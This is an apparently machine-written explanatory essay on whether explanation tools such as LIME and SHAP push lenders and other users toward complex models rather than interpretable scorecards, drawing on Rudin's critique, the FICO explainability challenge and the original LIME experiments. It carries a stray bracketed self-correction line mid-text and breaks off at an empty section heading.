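# How explanation tools affect the choice between interpretable and complex machine learning models

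## What the choice is and how an explanation tool could change it

A machine learning model learns from past cases to predict, for example, which borrowers will miss payments or which patients need a test. People who need a model can usually choose between a simple one and a much larger one. A person can read the whole simple model and see how it makes a prediction, while the larger one often predicts somewhat better but is too complex for anyone to follow. For about a decade, developers have also had ready-made software that takes a finished complex model and produces an account of why it gave a particular output. This may have changed which model people choose, since a lender that once rejected a complex model because nobody could explain a refusal might now accept it with the software attached.

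Critics think explanation tools have become an excuse for complex models that nobody needed. Defenders think the tools make accurate models safe enough to use. Both camps tend to assume that the tools change which models people choose, and they argue about whether the change is justified. But whether the tools have this effect is a separate question from whether the effect is good.

### A lender with two options

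The traditional way for a consumer lender to decide whether to approve a loan application is a points scorecard. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how it works. The lender divides each characteristic of a credit record, such as utilisation (the share of available credit that the applicant is already using), into categories. Each category gets a "weight of evidence", which measures how common it is among past defaulters compared with people who repaid. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes, supplies one coefficient per characteristic. The lender multiplies each category's weight of evidence by the characteristic's coefficient to get its points, then adds up the applicant's points and compares the total with a cutoff.

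A model like this can be very small. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a complete sleep apnea screening model in five lines: 4 points for age 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 for at least 40, and minus 6 for a female patient. Anyone who scores above 1 screens positive.

The drawback of this simplicity is that utilisation of 85 percent gets the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year credit file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. With gradient-boosted decision trees, the lender's other option, the effect of high utilisation can depend on payment history, because a single tree can use several characteristics. The training algorithm builds a long series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and the score is the sum of their outputs.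 But as *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) observes, a model made of hundreds of trees leaves the lender with no table of coefficients to hand to a regulator.

When a lender in the United States declines an applicant, Regulation B requires it to give specific reasons or to tell the applicant that they may ask for them. The reasons must relate to the factors that the lender scored. A lender that uses a scorecard can work from the points, but one that uses boosted trees needs another method, and the usual candidate is an explanation tool called SHAP.

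### Readable models, black boxes and faithful explanations

The scorecard is an interpretable model because a person can read and follow its structure. So are a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per characteristic. Rudin and colleagues use "black box" both for a formula too complicated for any human to understand and for one that its owner keeps secret. The lender's trees are a black box in the first sense. A secret five-line scorecard would be one in the second sense, and publishing it would help more than applying an explanation tool.

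Some researchers use "interpretable" more broadly. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) call a model interpretable when people can understand how it uses its inputs, even if they need a separate tool to do so. They argue that boosted trees can then be more interpretable than linear models. They simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model began to put weight on irrelevant characteristics. This is a fair warning about scorecards, since a person may follow every line of a model and still learn something false about the world. The warning probably applies less to additive models, which can fit curved relationships.

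A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a trained model's output without changing the model or its predictions. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) count the unchanged predictions as an advantage in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. They add that such methods suit banks, where quality checks already happen after a model is built.

An explanation's value depends heavily on its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a tool for a text model that highlights random ordinary words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers,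 even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. So an explanation can satisfy users and improve their accuracy without being faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg prefer measuring degrees of faithfulness to requiring perfect faithfulness, since a simplified account will depart from a complex model somewhere. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem for language models, where researchers rely on proxy tests that can disagree. The lender is better off in one respect, because it can inspect any split in its trees, although there are too many to follow.

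Jacovi and Goldberg argue that somebody also has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". This is trivial for a five-line scorecard, but they point to components of neural networks that researchers considered self-explanatory until later tests cast doubt on them.

### What the tools do, and what the readable alternatives do

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the complex model on each, and fits a small linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the real record. The formula describes how the model behaves for records similar to this applicant's and may be wrong for others. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made the method fairly robust to the randomness of the copies, but *Accurate Ensembles,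 Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk, lists as a known limit that LIME's explanations can change from one run to the next.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides a single prediction into contributions that add up exactly:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the model's average output, and each other $\phi_i$ is one characteristic's share of the difference between that average and the applicant's output, calculated using the Shapley value from game theory. In an invented example, the average output is −2.0 on the log-odds scale (a default risk of about 12 percent) and one applicant's is −0.8 (about 31 percent). SHAP might divide the difference of 1.2 into +0.7 for utilisation, +0.6 for a recent missed payment and −0.1 for a long credit history. For many models, software can only approximate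 these shares, but Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found a fast way to compute them exactly for trees.

Even when the arithmetic is exact, a lender has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and utilisation of 53 percent. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, delinquency was the largest reason for the worse score. When they used passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, revolving credit became the largest reason, although the record and the model were the same. A lender with a scorecard also has to choose a comparison group, but it can see the points assigned to both the applicant and that group.

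A global surrogate model imitates the complex model across all cases. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes training the black box, collecting its predictions on a new dataset, and then training a readable model with those predictions as its target. The lender would keep making decisions with the boosted trees and show people a small tree that mimics them. But as Rudin and colleagues point out, if the imitation were perfect, the lender could discard the black box and use the imitation instead.

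A generalised additive model, by contrast, makes the decisions itself:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve for one characteristic, and the link function $g$ relates their sum to the predicted probability. Anyone can plot the curves to see how much each characteristic contributes. A scorecard is the special case in which every curve is a step function with a few whole-number values.

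Nori, Jenkins and colleagues at Microsoft presented the explainable boosting machine (EBM) in *InterpretML* (2019). It is an additive model trained with the same technique as the lender's trees, except that each step may use only one characteristic. It can also include terms for selected pairs of characteristics. Once the model is trained, the curve for each characteristic works as a look-up table, so the explanation of a decline is the calculation that produced it. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) therefore describes an EBM's explanations of individual predictions as exact.

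An exact explanation of a model can show a relationship that makes little sense. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained an explainable boosting machine (EBM) on consumer loans and found that its term for loan amount and income together implied more defaults among people with small loans and high salaries. They concluded that a lender could sometimes leave out such pair terms, which improved one accuracy measure by at most 0.4 percent.

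### Who chooses, and what pushes them towards simplicity

The developer builds the model, and the deployer, here the lender, selects a system and puts it to use. One firm may do both, but a small lender that buys its scores from a vendor is only a deployer.

A developer who can read a model can find its mistakes, and a short model has fewer places where errors can occur. Rudin and colleagues note, for example, that people make more typing errors when they enter 130 inputs by hand than when they enter 5. They also concede that a readable model can take more work to build, because the optimisation is harder and experts may need several rounds to agree on what "readable" should mean. Developers therefore often choose a complex model for convenience.

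The lender has to defend its decisions to applicants and to its own staff. Ribeiro and colleagues started from the premise that people won't use a model they don't trust. According to Schwartz and colleagues, logistic regression and closely related models are still the dominant way to estimate default risk, mainly because people can interpret them.

Regulators seldom choose models themselves, but they set the rules for those who do. Schwartz and colleagues cite advice from the European Banking Authority to avoid overly complex modelling where a simpler approach gives similar results. In *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues treat the limited explainability of complex models as a significant problem for financial institutions and their regulators.

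All these pressures come from problems that users, developers or regulators face because nobody can read the model. These problems include missed errors, legal risk and lost trust.

### A made-up calculation

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a lender values its current scorecard at 0. Boosted trees would add 3 units of value through better predictions but lose 5 through their opacity, for a net value of −2, so the lender keeps the scorecard. The lender then starts using SHAP and comes to believe that the loss from opacity is only 2. The trees now appear to be worth 1, so the lender switches. The switch is right only if the actual loss from opacity is less than 3.

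| Situation | Accuracy gain | Perceived opacity cost | Real opacity cost | Lender picks | Real result against the scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 3 | 5 | 5 | Scorecard | 0 |
| Tool does all the lender believes | 3 | 2 | 2 | Boosted trees | +1 |
| Tool does less than the lender believes | 3 | 2 | 4 | Boosted trees | −1 |

The lender makes the same switch in both rows with a tool, so an observer who recorded only the switch would have good evidence that the tool caused it but no evidence on whether the tool helped. The tool in the last row does remove one unit of opacity cost, but the lender still ends up worse off because it acted as though the tool had removed three. The switch breaks even when the actual opacity cost falls to 3.

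The answer depends on the starting assumptions. If the accuracy gain were 6, the lender would use boosted trees even without SHAP. A tool that lowered the real cost from 5 to 4 would then be worth 1 unit to the lender but wouldn't change its choice. If instead the gain were still 3 and an EBM captured 2 of those units at no opacity cost, the lender would do better with the EBM, because explained trees would be worth 1 at best. In that case, the explained trees should be compared with the EBM rather than the scorecard.

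The units also don't show whose value they measure. When a missed error leads the model to wrongly decline an applicant, the applicant bears much of the loss, and the lender is affected only through complaints, lawsuits or lost business. The lender's figure of 5 may therefore have been too low from the start.

### Where the camps part

Change any of the invented numbers and the verdict can flip, so the dispute is largely about what the real ones are.

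One disagreement concerns the accuracy gap, the difference in predictive performance between the best complex model and the best interpretable model on the same task. Credit researchers usually measure performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods with gains of 3 to 5 AUC points for ensembles, which include boosted trees. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* calls the margin of ensembles over logistic regression "material but not overwhelming". On Lending Club data, Schwartz and colleagues got an AUC of 0.665 from logistic regression, 0.669 from boosted trees and 0.674 from an EBM, but they did not tune the models much, and I wouldn't rank the models on differences that small.

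[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should end "though they did not tune the models much, and differences that small cannot support a ranking."]

Rudin and colleagues expect small gaps on data of this kind because of the Rashomon set, which consists of all the models in a given class that predict almost as well as the best one. A larger set is more likely to contain a readable model. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, doubt that this holds for images and language, where decades of work on simpler methods fell short.

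The camps also disagree about how much a tool reduces the actual drawbacks of an opaque model. It may reduce some but not others. For example, SHAP can help the lender write its decline letters, but it can't stop a clerk from mistyping an income. Rudin and colleagues fear that misleading explanations create misplaced trust, making the drawbacks seem to shrink more than they do. Crook and colleagues answer that even an incomplete explanation can be enough if it exposes a defect, such as reliance on irrelevant features.

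The calculation assumed that people respond to the tools, but they may not. According to Crook and colleagues, Rudin attributes the spread of opaque models to a mistaken belief that accuracy requires them. People who hold that belief might choose boosted trees whether or not they had SHAP. A tool can even lead people toward a readable model. Schwartz and colleagues used SHAP on a boosted-tree model to pick out 10 useful characteristics from 87, then trained an EBM on those 10. The resulting model was readable and predicted about as well as the full black box.

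## The case that explanation tools keep unnecessary black boxes in use

Much of the critics' case comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she warned that explaining black boxes, rather than building readable models from the start, was likely to "perpetuate bad practices". In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues also argued that people often use explainability methods as an excuse for a black box, whether or not they need one.

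The criticism that explanation tools keep unnecessary black boxes in use concerns high-stakes decisions such as bail, medical treatment and credit. Rudin and colleagues don't ask for interpretable models in advertising, or where a person can check the output afterwards, as with software that outlines the chambers of the heart. The criticism also depends on their view that interpretable models are almost as accurate as complex ones on data like a credit file. If that is wrong, the black box may be necessary, and the criticism is much weaker.

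### Why nobody looks for the simpler model

Many researchers believe that more complex models are more accurate. Rudin illustrates this belief with a chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The axes have no units, and the curve isn't based on data. People who believe in the curve don't try to build an interpretable model because they assume it would be less accurate.

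An explanation tool removes one of the remaining reasons to look for an interpretable model. Suppose a team has trained boosted trees and the SHAP output looks sensible. Nobody complains, so the team doesn't find out whether a scorecard would have done as well. Rudin and colleagues think reasonable-looking explanations can undermine the search for an equally accurate interpretable model in this way.

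Rudin thinks a team that settles for an explained black box may also lose accuracy. She worked on a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, using data that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s. The algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 percent. But when her team could read a model, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate final models were small. This is one researcher's account of her own project, and we can't tell from it how a team with a black box and a good explanation tool would have done on the same data.

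Rudin also blamed training and software, because researchers learn deep learning and the standard toolkits offered little for building interpretable models. The complaint about software is now out of date. Microsoft's InterpretML includes the explainable boosting machine, and *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes an IBM toolkit that includes LIME and SHAP as well as methods for training small rule sets, so a developer who installs it for the explanations also gets an interpretable alternative.

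### Reviewers who stop objecting, and owners who keep a secret

A manager or compliance officer may refuse to use a model that nobody can explain. According to Rudin and colleagues, explanations lend authority to a black box, so someone who would otherwise have refused the model may accept it.

The best example of an explanation tool helping to keep a black box in use is one that Arya and colleagues report as a success. The IT division of a large corporation had a language model that sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with close to 95 percent accuracy, but staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. The team then applied a method that finds the minimum content that must be present, and the content that must be absent, for a complaint to keep its classification. Experts judged about 80 percent of the explanations of misclassified complaints reasonable,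 compared with 40 percent for an earlier method resembling LIME. They said that in most cases the explanation showed the mistake was acceptable, which they found useful for building trust.

Opposition to a black box softened after an explanation tool arrived, even though the tool had not made the model more accurate, which is the effect the critics describe. The experts were also rating the plausibility of the explanations, or how reasonable they looked, which may have little to do with their faithfulness to the model. It is much less clear that the black box was unnecessary, because the account mentions no interpretable alternative, and one would be hard to build for free text with hundreds of categories.

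An explanation tool may satisfy the law as easily as it satisfies a manager. Rudin reads the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as requiring at most an explanation, and she finds it unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful. On that reading, a firm complies by supplying any plausible explanation, and a reviewer has no legal ground to ask for a simpler model.

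Vendors have a financial reason to prefer black boxes. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. That model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. There is no obvious way to sell licences for a model this simple. Vendors also have little to lose from errors, since a mistyped input may keep someone in prison for extra years without affecting the company.

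COMPAS does not fit the case against explanation tools well, though. By Rudin's own account, no machine learning algorithm produced it, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the owner published it. COMPAS shows that secrecy can be profitable and that courts will buy a secret model, but this secrecy does not depend on LIME or SHAP.

Consumer credit fits the argument better, because US lenders have to give reasons. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, including Rudin, 2021) describes messages that a person might receive with a proprietary credit score. One praises the person for using little of the available credit, and another warns that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. The messages leave it unclear whether the person should use more credit or less. Perhaps the answer is to open accounts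 and leave them unused, but only someone who has seen the formula can tell. The company can therefore give reasons while keeping its formula secret.

### Two models to debug

Once a firm adds an explanation model, it has two models that can be wrong. Rudin points out that if an explanation agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Suppose an explanation lists high income as a reason for rejecting a loan applicant. Either the black box wrongly penalizes high income or the explanation misdescribes the black box. With a scorecard, only the model itself can be wrong, and the developer can check by looking up the points it assigns to income.

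An explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race beyond what age and criminal history accounted for. Rudin objects that race is correlated with both, so an approximation can use race to mimic a model that doesn't use race at all. If she is right, the explanation misled its readers, but it led them to attack the black box, so bad explanations don't always protect the model they describe.

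Rudin concedes that a black box with an explanation can be easier to debug than the same black box without one, which helps her opponents' case. She discusses a neural network for reading chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which described the type of x-ray machine rather than the patient's lungs. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. Her complaint is that an explained black box is still worse than an interpretable model.

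Explanations can also distract people from typing errors, which are more likely on long forms. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 5 percent of forms with 5 entries. An explanation might still help if it lists the mistyped entry and the person affected notices the error.

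### The 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge

In December 2017 FICO, the company behind the predominant US consumer credit score, joined Google and several universities in announcing the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, a public contest that put much of this argument to a practical test. Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google* quotes FICO's reason, which was that machine learning algorithms could not meet regulatory requirements without explanations, so financial institutions could not adopt them. In their call, which the website Data Science Central reposted, the organisers hoped that understanding complex models would "pave the way for their wide adoption in practice". They shared the critics' view that explanations would lead lenders to use more complex models, but they favoured that outcome.

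FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit, each with 23 characteristics from credit bureau records. Entrants had to predict whether each borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain both the model as a whole and its individual predictions. For several characteristics, FICO wanted the predicted risk to move in only one direction, so that, for instance, a longer credit history could never raise the predicted risk.

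Accounts differ on what kind of model the organisers expected. The trade publication insideARM described the task as creating a black box and explaining it. The call was for models with "both high accuracy and explainability", plus written explanations of how a trained model worked. This allowed a readable model but didn't require one. Chen, Lin and colleagues read the guidelines the same way in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the paper on the Duke team's entry. In their 2021 paper, they write that the vast majority of entrants built black boxes and explained them, but they give no count.

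The Duke team, which included Rudin, built a readable model. They sorted the 23 characteristics into 10 groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. A small scorecard for each group produces a probability of default from that group alone, and a second layer weights and combines these into a final probability. A website shows the entire calculation. For one demonstration applicant, the model gives a 95.2 percent risk of default, with delinquency contributing 1.973 points and length of credit history 1.947.

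Chen and colleagues later compared this model with others on the FICO data. They converted each characteristic into a set of yes-or-no features, such as whether an outside risk score is below 64, and gave the standard models both the converted and the original data.

| Model | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, converted data | AUC, converted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke two-layer model | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
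| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest (many averaged trees) | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The accuracies varied by about 2 percentage points from one test sample to another, so the Duke model's small lead over the next three is weak evidence that it is more accurate. But on this dataset, the team lost no measurable accuracy by using a model that people can read. How they prepared the data mattered more than whether they used logistic regression or a neural network. The team made the comparison itself, but IBM's account of the contest supports it, putting the best accuracy of any model at around 74 percent.

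IBM won first place with a model even simpler than Duke's. It had two rules of three conditions each and, by the company's figures, an accuracy of 72 percent. Arya and colleagues, citing a presentation by FICO, report that data scientists who knew the field saw each entry's explanations without the model's predictions and had to work out what the model would predict. Their success counted for 70 percent of the score and their speed for 30 percent. FICO did not disclose the scores. This test favours a two-rule model, and by this account the score did not reward predicting actual defaults well. Chen and colleagues complain that the rules leave out most of an applicant's credit history and that a yes-or-no answer can't rank applicants by risk. They measured an AUC of only 0.621 for IBM's method.

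A team of New York University students won second place with a visual tool for black boxes that shows applicants which changes would reverse a decision. NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* names two undergraduates on the team, Oscar Gomez and Steffen Holter. The Duke team received a separate FICO Recognition Award.

Two of the three honoured entries were readable models, yet FICO announced that the winners had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable". FICO may have meant the algorithm that searched for IBM's two rules, which is complex even though the rules aren't. But a lender who read only the press release would have been encouraged to explain a black box, when the results gave at least as much reason to replace it with a readable model.

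The Duke team had wondered from the start whether FICO wanted what they were building. In their 2018 paper, they suggested that a company might prefer a "secret sauce" and said they may have served FICO's customers better than FICO. This was a guess about motives, and there is some evidence against it. In a post about trying to beat the FICO score with newer methods, a FICO researcher wrote that highly predictive models needn't be black boxes, "at least not in credit scoring".

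### Whether the excuse is also the cause

The critics have shown that, on the FICO and Broward County data, a readable model performs about as well as the black boxes they compared it with. They have also given good reasons to think that an explanation can match a model's outputs while misstating how the model produced them. Their claims about how people behave have much weaker support. Rudin and colleagues infer from the state of the field that a plausible explanation stops people looking for a readable model, or that organisations adopt the tools as an excuse for keeping a black box.

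Showing that organizations use explanation tools to excuse black boxes would not prove that the tools keep those models in use, because people often decide first and justify afterwards. A lender that chose boosted trees out of habit will cite SHAP if it is available, but without SHAP the lender might cite accuracy figures and keep the trees. Rudin's own list of reasons for the spread of black boxes strengthens this objection, because profit, training and belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability could each lead to a black box without an explanation tool.

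The reply is weaker where a regulator or a risk committee would have blocked the unexplained model. Whatever persuades them to approve it is then part of the reason it is used, whether or not the lender was sincere. The contest was similar, because an entry without explanations would not have met the task, so entrants with black boxes needed some method of explaining them. FICO's 2017 statement suggests that lenders were in the same position, although FICO was promoting a contest at the time.

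Similar arguments have come from outside Rudin's group. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) writes that researchers mostly prefer post-hoc explanation because they assume that interpretable models inevitably perform worse, which need not be true for tabular data. This agrees with Rudin that the assumption is mistaken, but treats it as the reason researchers choose explanation tools. It therefore supports the reply above at least as well as the claim that the tools keep unnecessary black boxes in use. It is also weak independent support, since Zapata Gonzalez cites Rudin's work for the point.

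Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that an explanation which varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none, because it gives a false impression of transparency. He also argues that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model. But he thinks Rudin's remedy belongs to a time when developers could still choose between a readable model and a black box. In many areas, he writes, large language models have ended that choice, because nobody can replace one with a decision tree.

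IBM's experience includes a case in which an explanation tool instead helped a readable model compete with a complex one. Engineers at a semiconductor manufacturer wanted a small decision tree to predict chip quality because they were comfortable reading one. Arya and colleagues used a method from the explanation toolkit to transfer information from an accurate neural network to the tree, which improved the tree's performance by about 13 percent. The engineers then used what they learned from the tree to control the process more tightly.

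### Rudin's proposed rule

Rudin proposes that, whatever anyone's motives, nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. A company that sold one anyway might be guilty of something like false advertising. To replace the lost licence fees, she suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing it to the public. She admits that the rule would not solve every problem and that, if regulators applied it too broadly, companies might stay out of areas where machine learning could do some good.

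Rudin's rule would be hard to apply as worded. IBM's two rules came within about 2 percentage points of the best accuracy in the FICO contest but were far worse at ranking applicants. Whether they perform at the same level as the best model depends on the measure and on how large a difference is allowed, and Rudin specifies neither. A seller also can't prove that no readable model exists, only that it looked for one and failed.

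Rudin offers a weaker version that avoids some of this, in which an organisation that introduces a black box has to report how accurately interpretable methods perform on the same task. The organisation would at least have to try those methods, and she expects the risk of criticism to make it try properly. The Duke results show how much would depend on a proper attempt. On carefully prepared data, boosted trees reach 73.2 percent and logistic regression reaches 73.1. A firm that ran logistic regression on FICO's original data would have reported only 69.9 percent, and the black box would have looked worth having.

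## The case that explanation tools make complex models acceptable

On the FICO data, a lender could have switched to an interpretable model with no measurable loss of accuracy. Defenders of explanation tools usually have in mind tasks where the loss would be larger. If a complex model predicts better, refusing to use it also harms people, such as patients whose disease the simpler model misses or borrowers it wrongly turns down. These people rarely complain, because nobody tells them that another model would have got their case right.

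### What a refusal costs

Suppose 1,000 of the people screened in a health programme have a disease. An interpretable model detects 850 of them, and a neural network detects 900 with the same number of false alarms. A health service that insists on the interpretable model would miss 50 more patients.

Suppose the network relies on a quirk of one type of scanner. A clinic that sees 200 of the 1,000 patients buys a different scanner, and the network finds only 60 percent of the cases there. Its total falls to 840, ten fewer than the readable model finds if the new scanner doesn't affect that model. The network stays ahead only if it finds more than 65 percent of the cases at that clinic.

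Defenders think an explanation tool can reveal the quirk early enough to fix it, so the service keeps the 50 extra patients. Critics can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that the network ever had a 50-patient advantage, or that the tool would have found the quirk. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanation tools but think people should decide case by case whether to give up accuracy for a model they can understand.

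### Why the toolmakers built them

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, argued for separating the explanation from the model in a position paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016). People can take in only so much at once, so an understandable model has to be small. But a model that judges whether a sentence is favourable needs a large vocabulary and has to cope with words like "not" that change the meaning of others. They thought no short set of rules or small tree could do this accurately, and they expected the same problem with images and sound. With a separate tool, the model can be as complex as the task requires while the explanation stays short enough to read. In another paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), they wrote that this approach avoids having to give up accuracy.

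When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they similarly wrote that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often hard for even experts to interpret. But their aim was narrower. Several explanation methods already existed and it was unclear when to prefer one over another, so they brought them into a single framework.

Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, also made two concessions that bring them close to their critics. They wrote that people prefer a readable model to a black box when the two are equally accurate, because the readable model is transparent. They added that a black box may be unacceptable, or even illegal, where the law or ethics requires an exact explanation. Rudin would accept both points. She and the toolmakers disagree mainly about how often a readable model is accurate enough, and Ribeiro and colleagues were thinking more of text and images than of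 credit files.

Their position paper also argues that LIME makes it easier to switch models. A firm that commits to one kind of readable model has to retrain its staff when it changes to another, because a rule list and a set of curves take different skills to read. With LIME, the firm can replace the model and keep the same style of explanation. The authors used LIME on random forests, neural networks and linear models, among others. The firm can also adjust the amount of detail to suit different readers. The paper cites one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050.

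Easier switching between models probably helps complex models most, since they had no explanations before. But it can also help a lender go back to a scorecard. If its staff already read LIME charts, the lender could compare the two models in the same format, then switch without retraining anyone.

The common format can mislead readers, as one of the paper's examples shows. A neural network rated the sentence "This is not bad" as favourable, and LIME gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad" because only the combination makes the sentence favourable. These weights are reasonable for this sentence, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from them that the network treats "bad" as praise.

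### A classifier that read the headers

The best worked example of an explanation exposing a fault comes from the original LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell internet discussion group posts about Christianity from those about atheism. The model separated the two kinds of post with a curved boundary too complicated to read, and it correctly classified 94 percent of the posts held back for testing.

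When LIME explained one of the model's predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. Deleting the message headers didn't solve the problem, because the model then relied on the names of people who posted often.

The researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject to test the model on text other than the original posts. It classified 57.3 percent of them correctly, when guessing would get about 50. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of the misleading words by hand, got 69.0 percent. On the original test posts, however, the second version scored 88.6 percent and the first scored 94.0, so a team that looked only at those scores would have deployed the worse model.

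People with no training in machine learning could also repair the model. The researchers hired crowd workers, showed them LIME explanations for ten posts and asked them to mark words that the model should ignore. They retrained the model without those words and passed it to new workers, for three rounds in total. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers never saw those pages. Each sequence of repairs took just under 11 minutes on average.

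This is good evidence that an explanation can help people fix a complex model. It is weaker evidence for choosing such a model, because the experiment only compared the same black box with and without explanations. A logistic regression trained on the same words would have had a weight for "Posting" that anyone could look up, though it would have been one among thousands. The researchers also chose this dataset because they knew it was flawed.

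The web pages alone would have shown that the model was bad. LIME showed why, and it gave a warning without needing new data. That warning is still valuable, because a team that doesn't suspect a problem may never collect the web pages.

The same paper offers some evidence against the fear that explanations make people trust whatever they see. The researchers deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten trusted the model at first, but only three did after seeing the explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. But the fault was crude and the students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, so a busy loan officer facing a subtler fault might do much worse.

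### Faults nobody thought to test for

An explanation might reveal a bias that a team does not suspect or lacks the data to measure. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, point out that fairness measures require knowing the relevant attribute in advance, and that data on race or disability can be hard to obtain. An explanation might show, for example, that a hiring model gives weight to the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club", even if nobody has recorded the applicants' sex.

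They also describe faults that nobody would have thought to list in advance. One hospital accepted only candidates with programming experience for jobs that involved typing patient data into a computer. In another case, a clerk's application failed unless it mentioned floor-buffing. These cases show why open-ended inspection matters, but human investigators found the faults, and a readable hiring model would have made them just as visible.

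Madsen and colleagues think both explanation tools and interpretable models have had few successes. But they argue that firms use the tools, even for lending and insurance, because most lack the expertise to build a custom interpretable model. These firms start with an off-the-shelf general-purpose model and think about explaining it later. This argument is more convincing for text than for credit files, where standard toolkits now include interpretable models.

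### Reasons for the person affected

Explanation tools can also give an applicant something to act on. Crook and colleagues mention counterfactual explanations, which the New York University students built into their FICO entry. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their credit utilisation had been 40 percent instead of 85. The lender can check this by changing the figure and running the model again. So even with a black box, a lender with a legal duty to give reasons can make at least one kind of statement that is exactly true, and doesn't have to rely only on an approximation.

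Critics can reply that a true statement may still be selective. Paying off one card, waiting six months or asking for a smaller loan might each have changed the decision, and the lender chooses which to mention. With a scorecard, the applicant could in principle see all the options.

Babic and Cohen argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that explainability should be a moral or legal requirement only if it meets certain conditions, which it often doesn't and perhaps can't. If they are right, a tool can help a lender comply with a law requiring explanations without necessarily helping the applicant.

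### When a tool hides a fault

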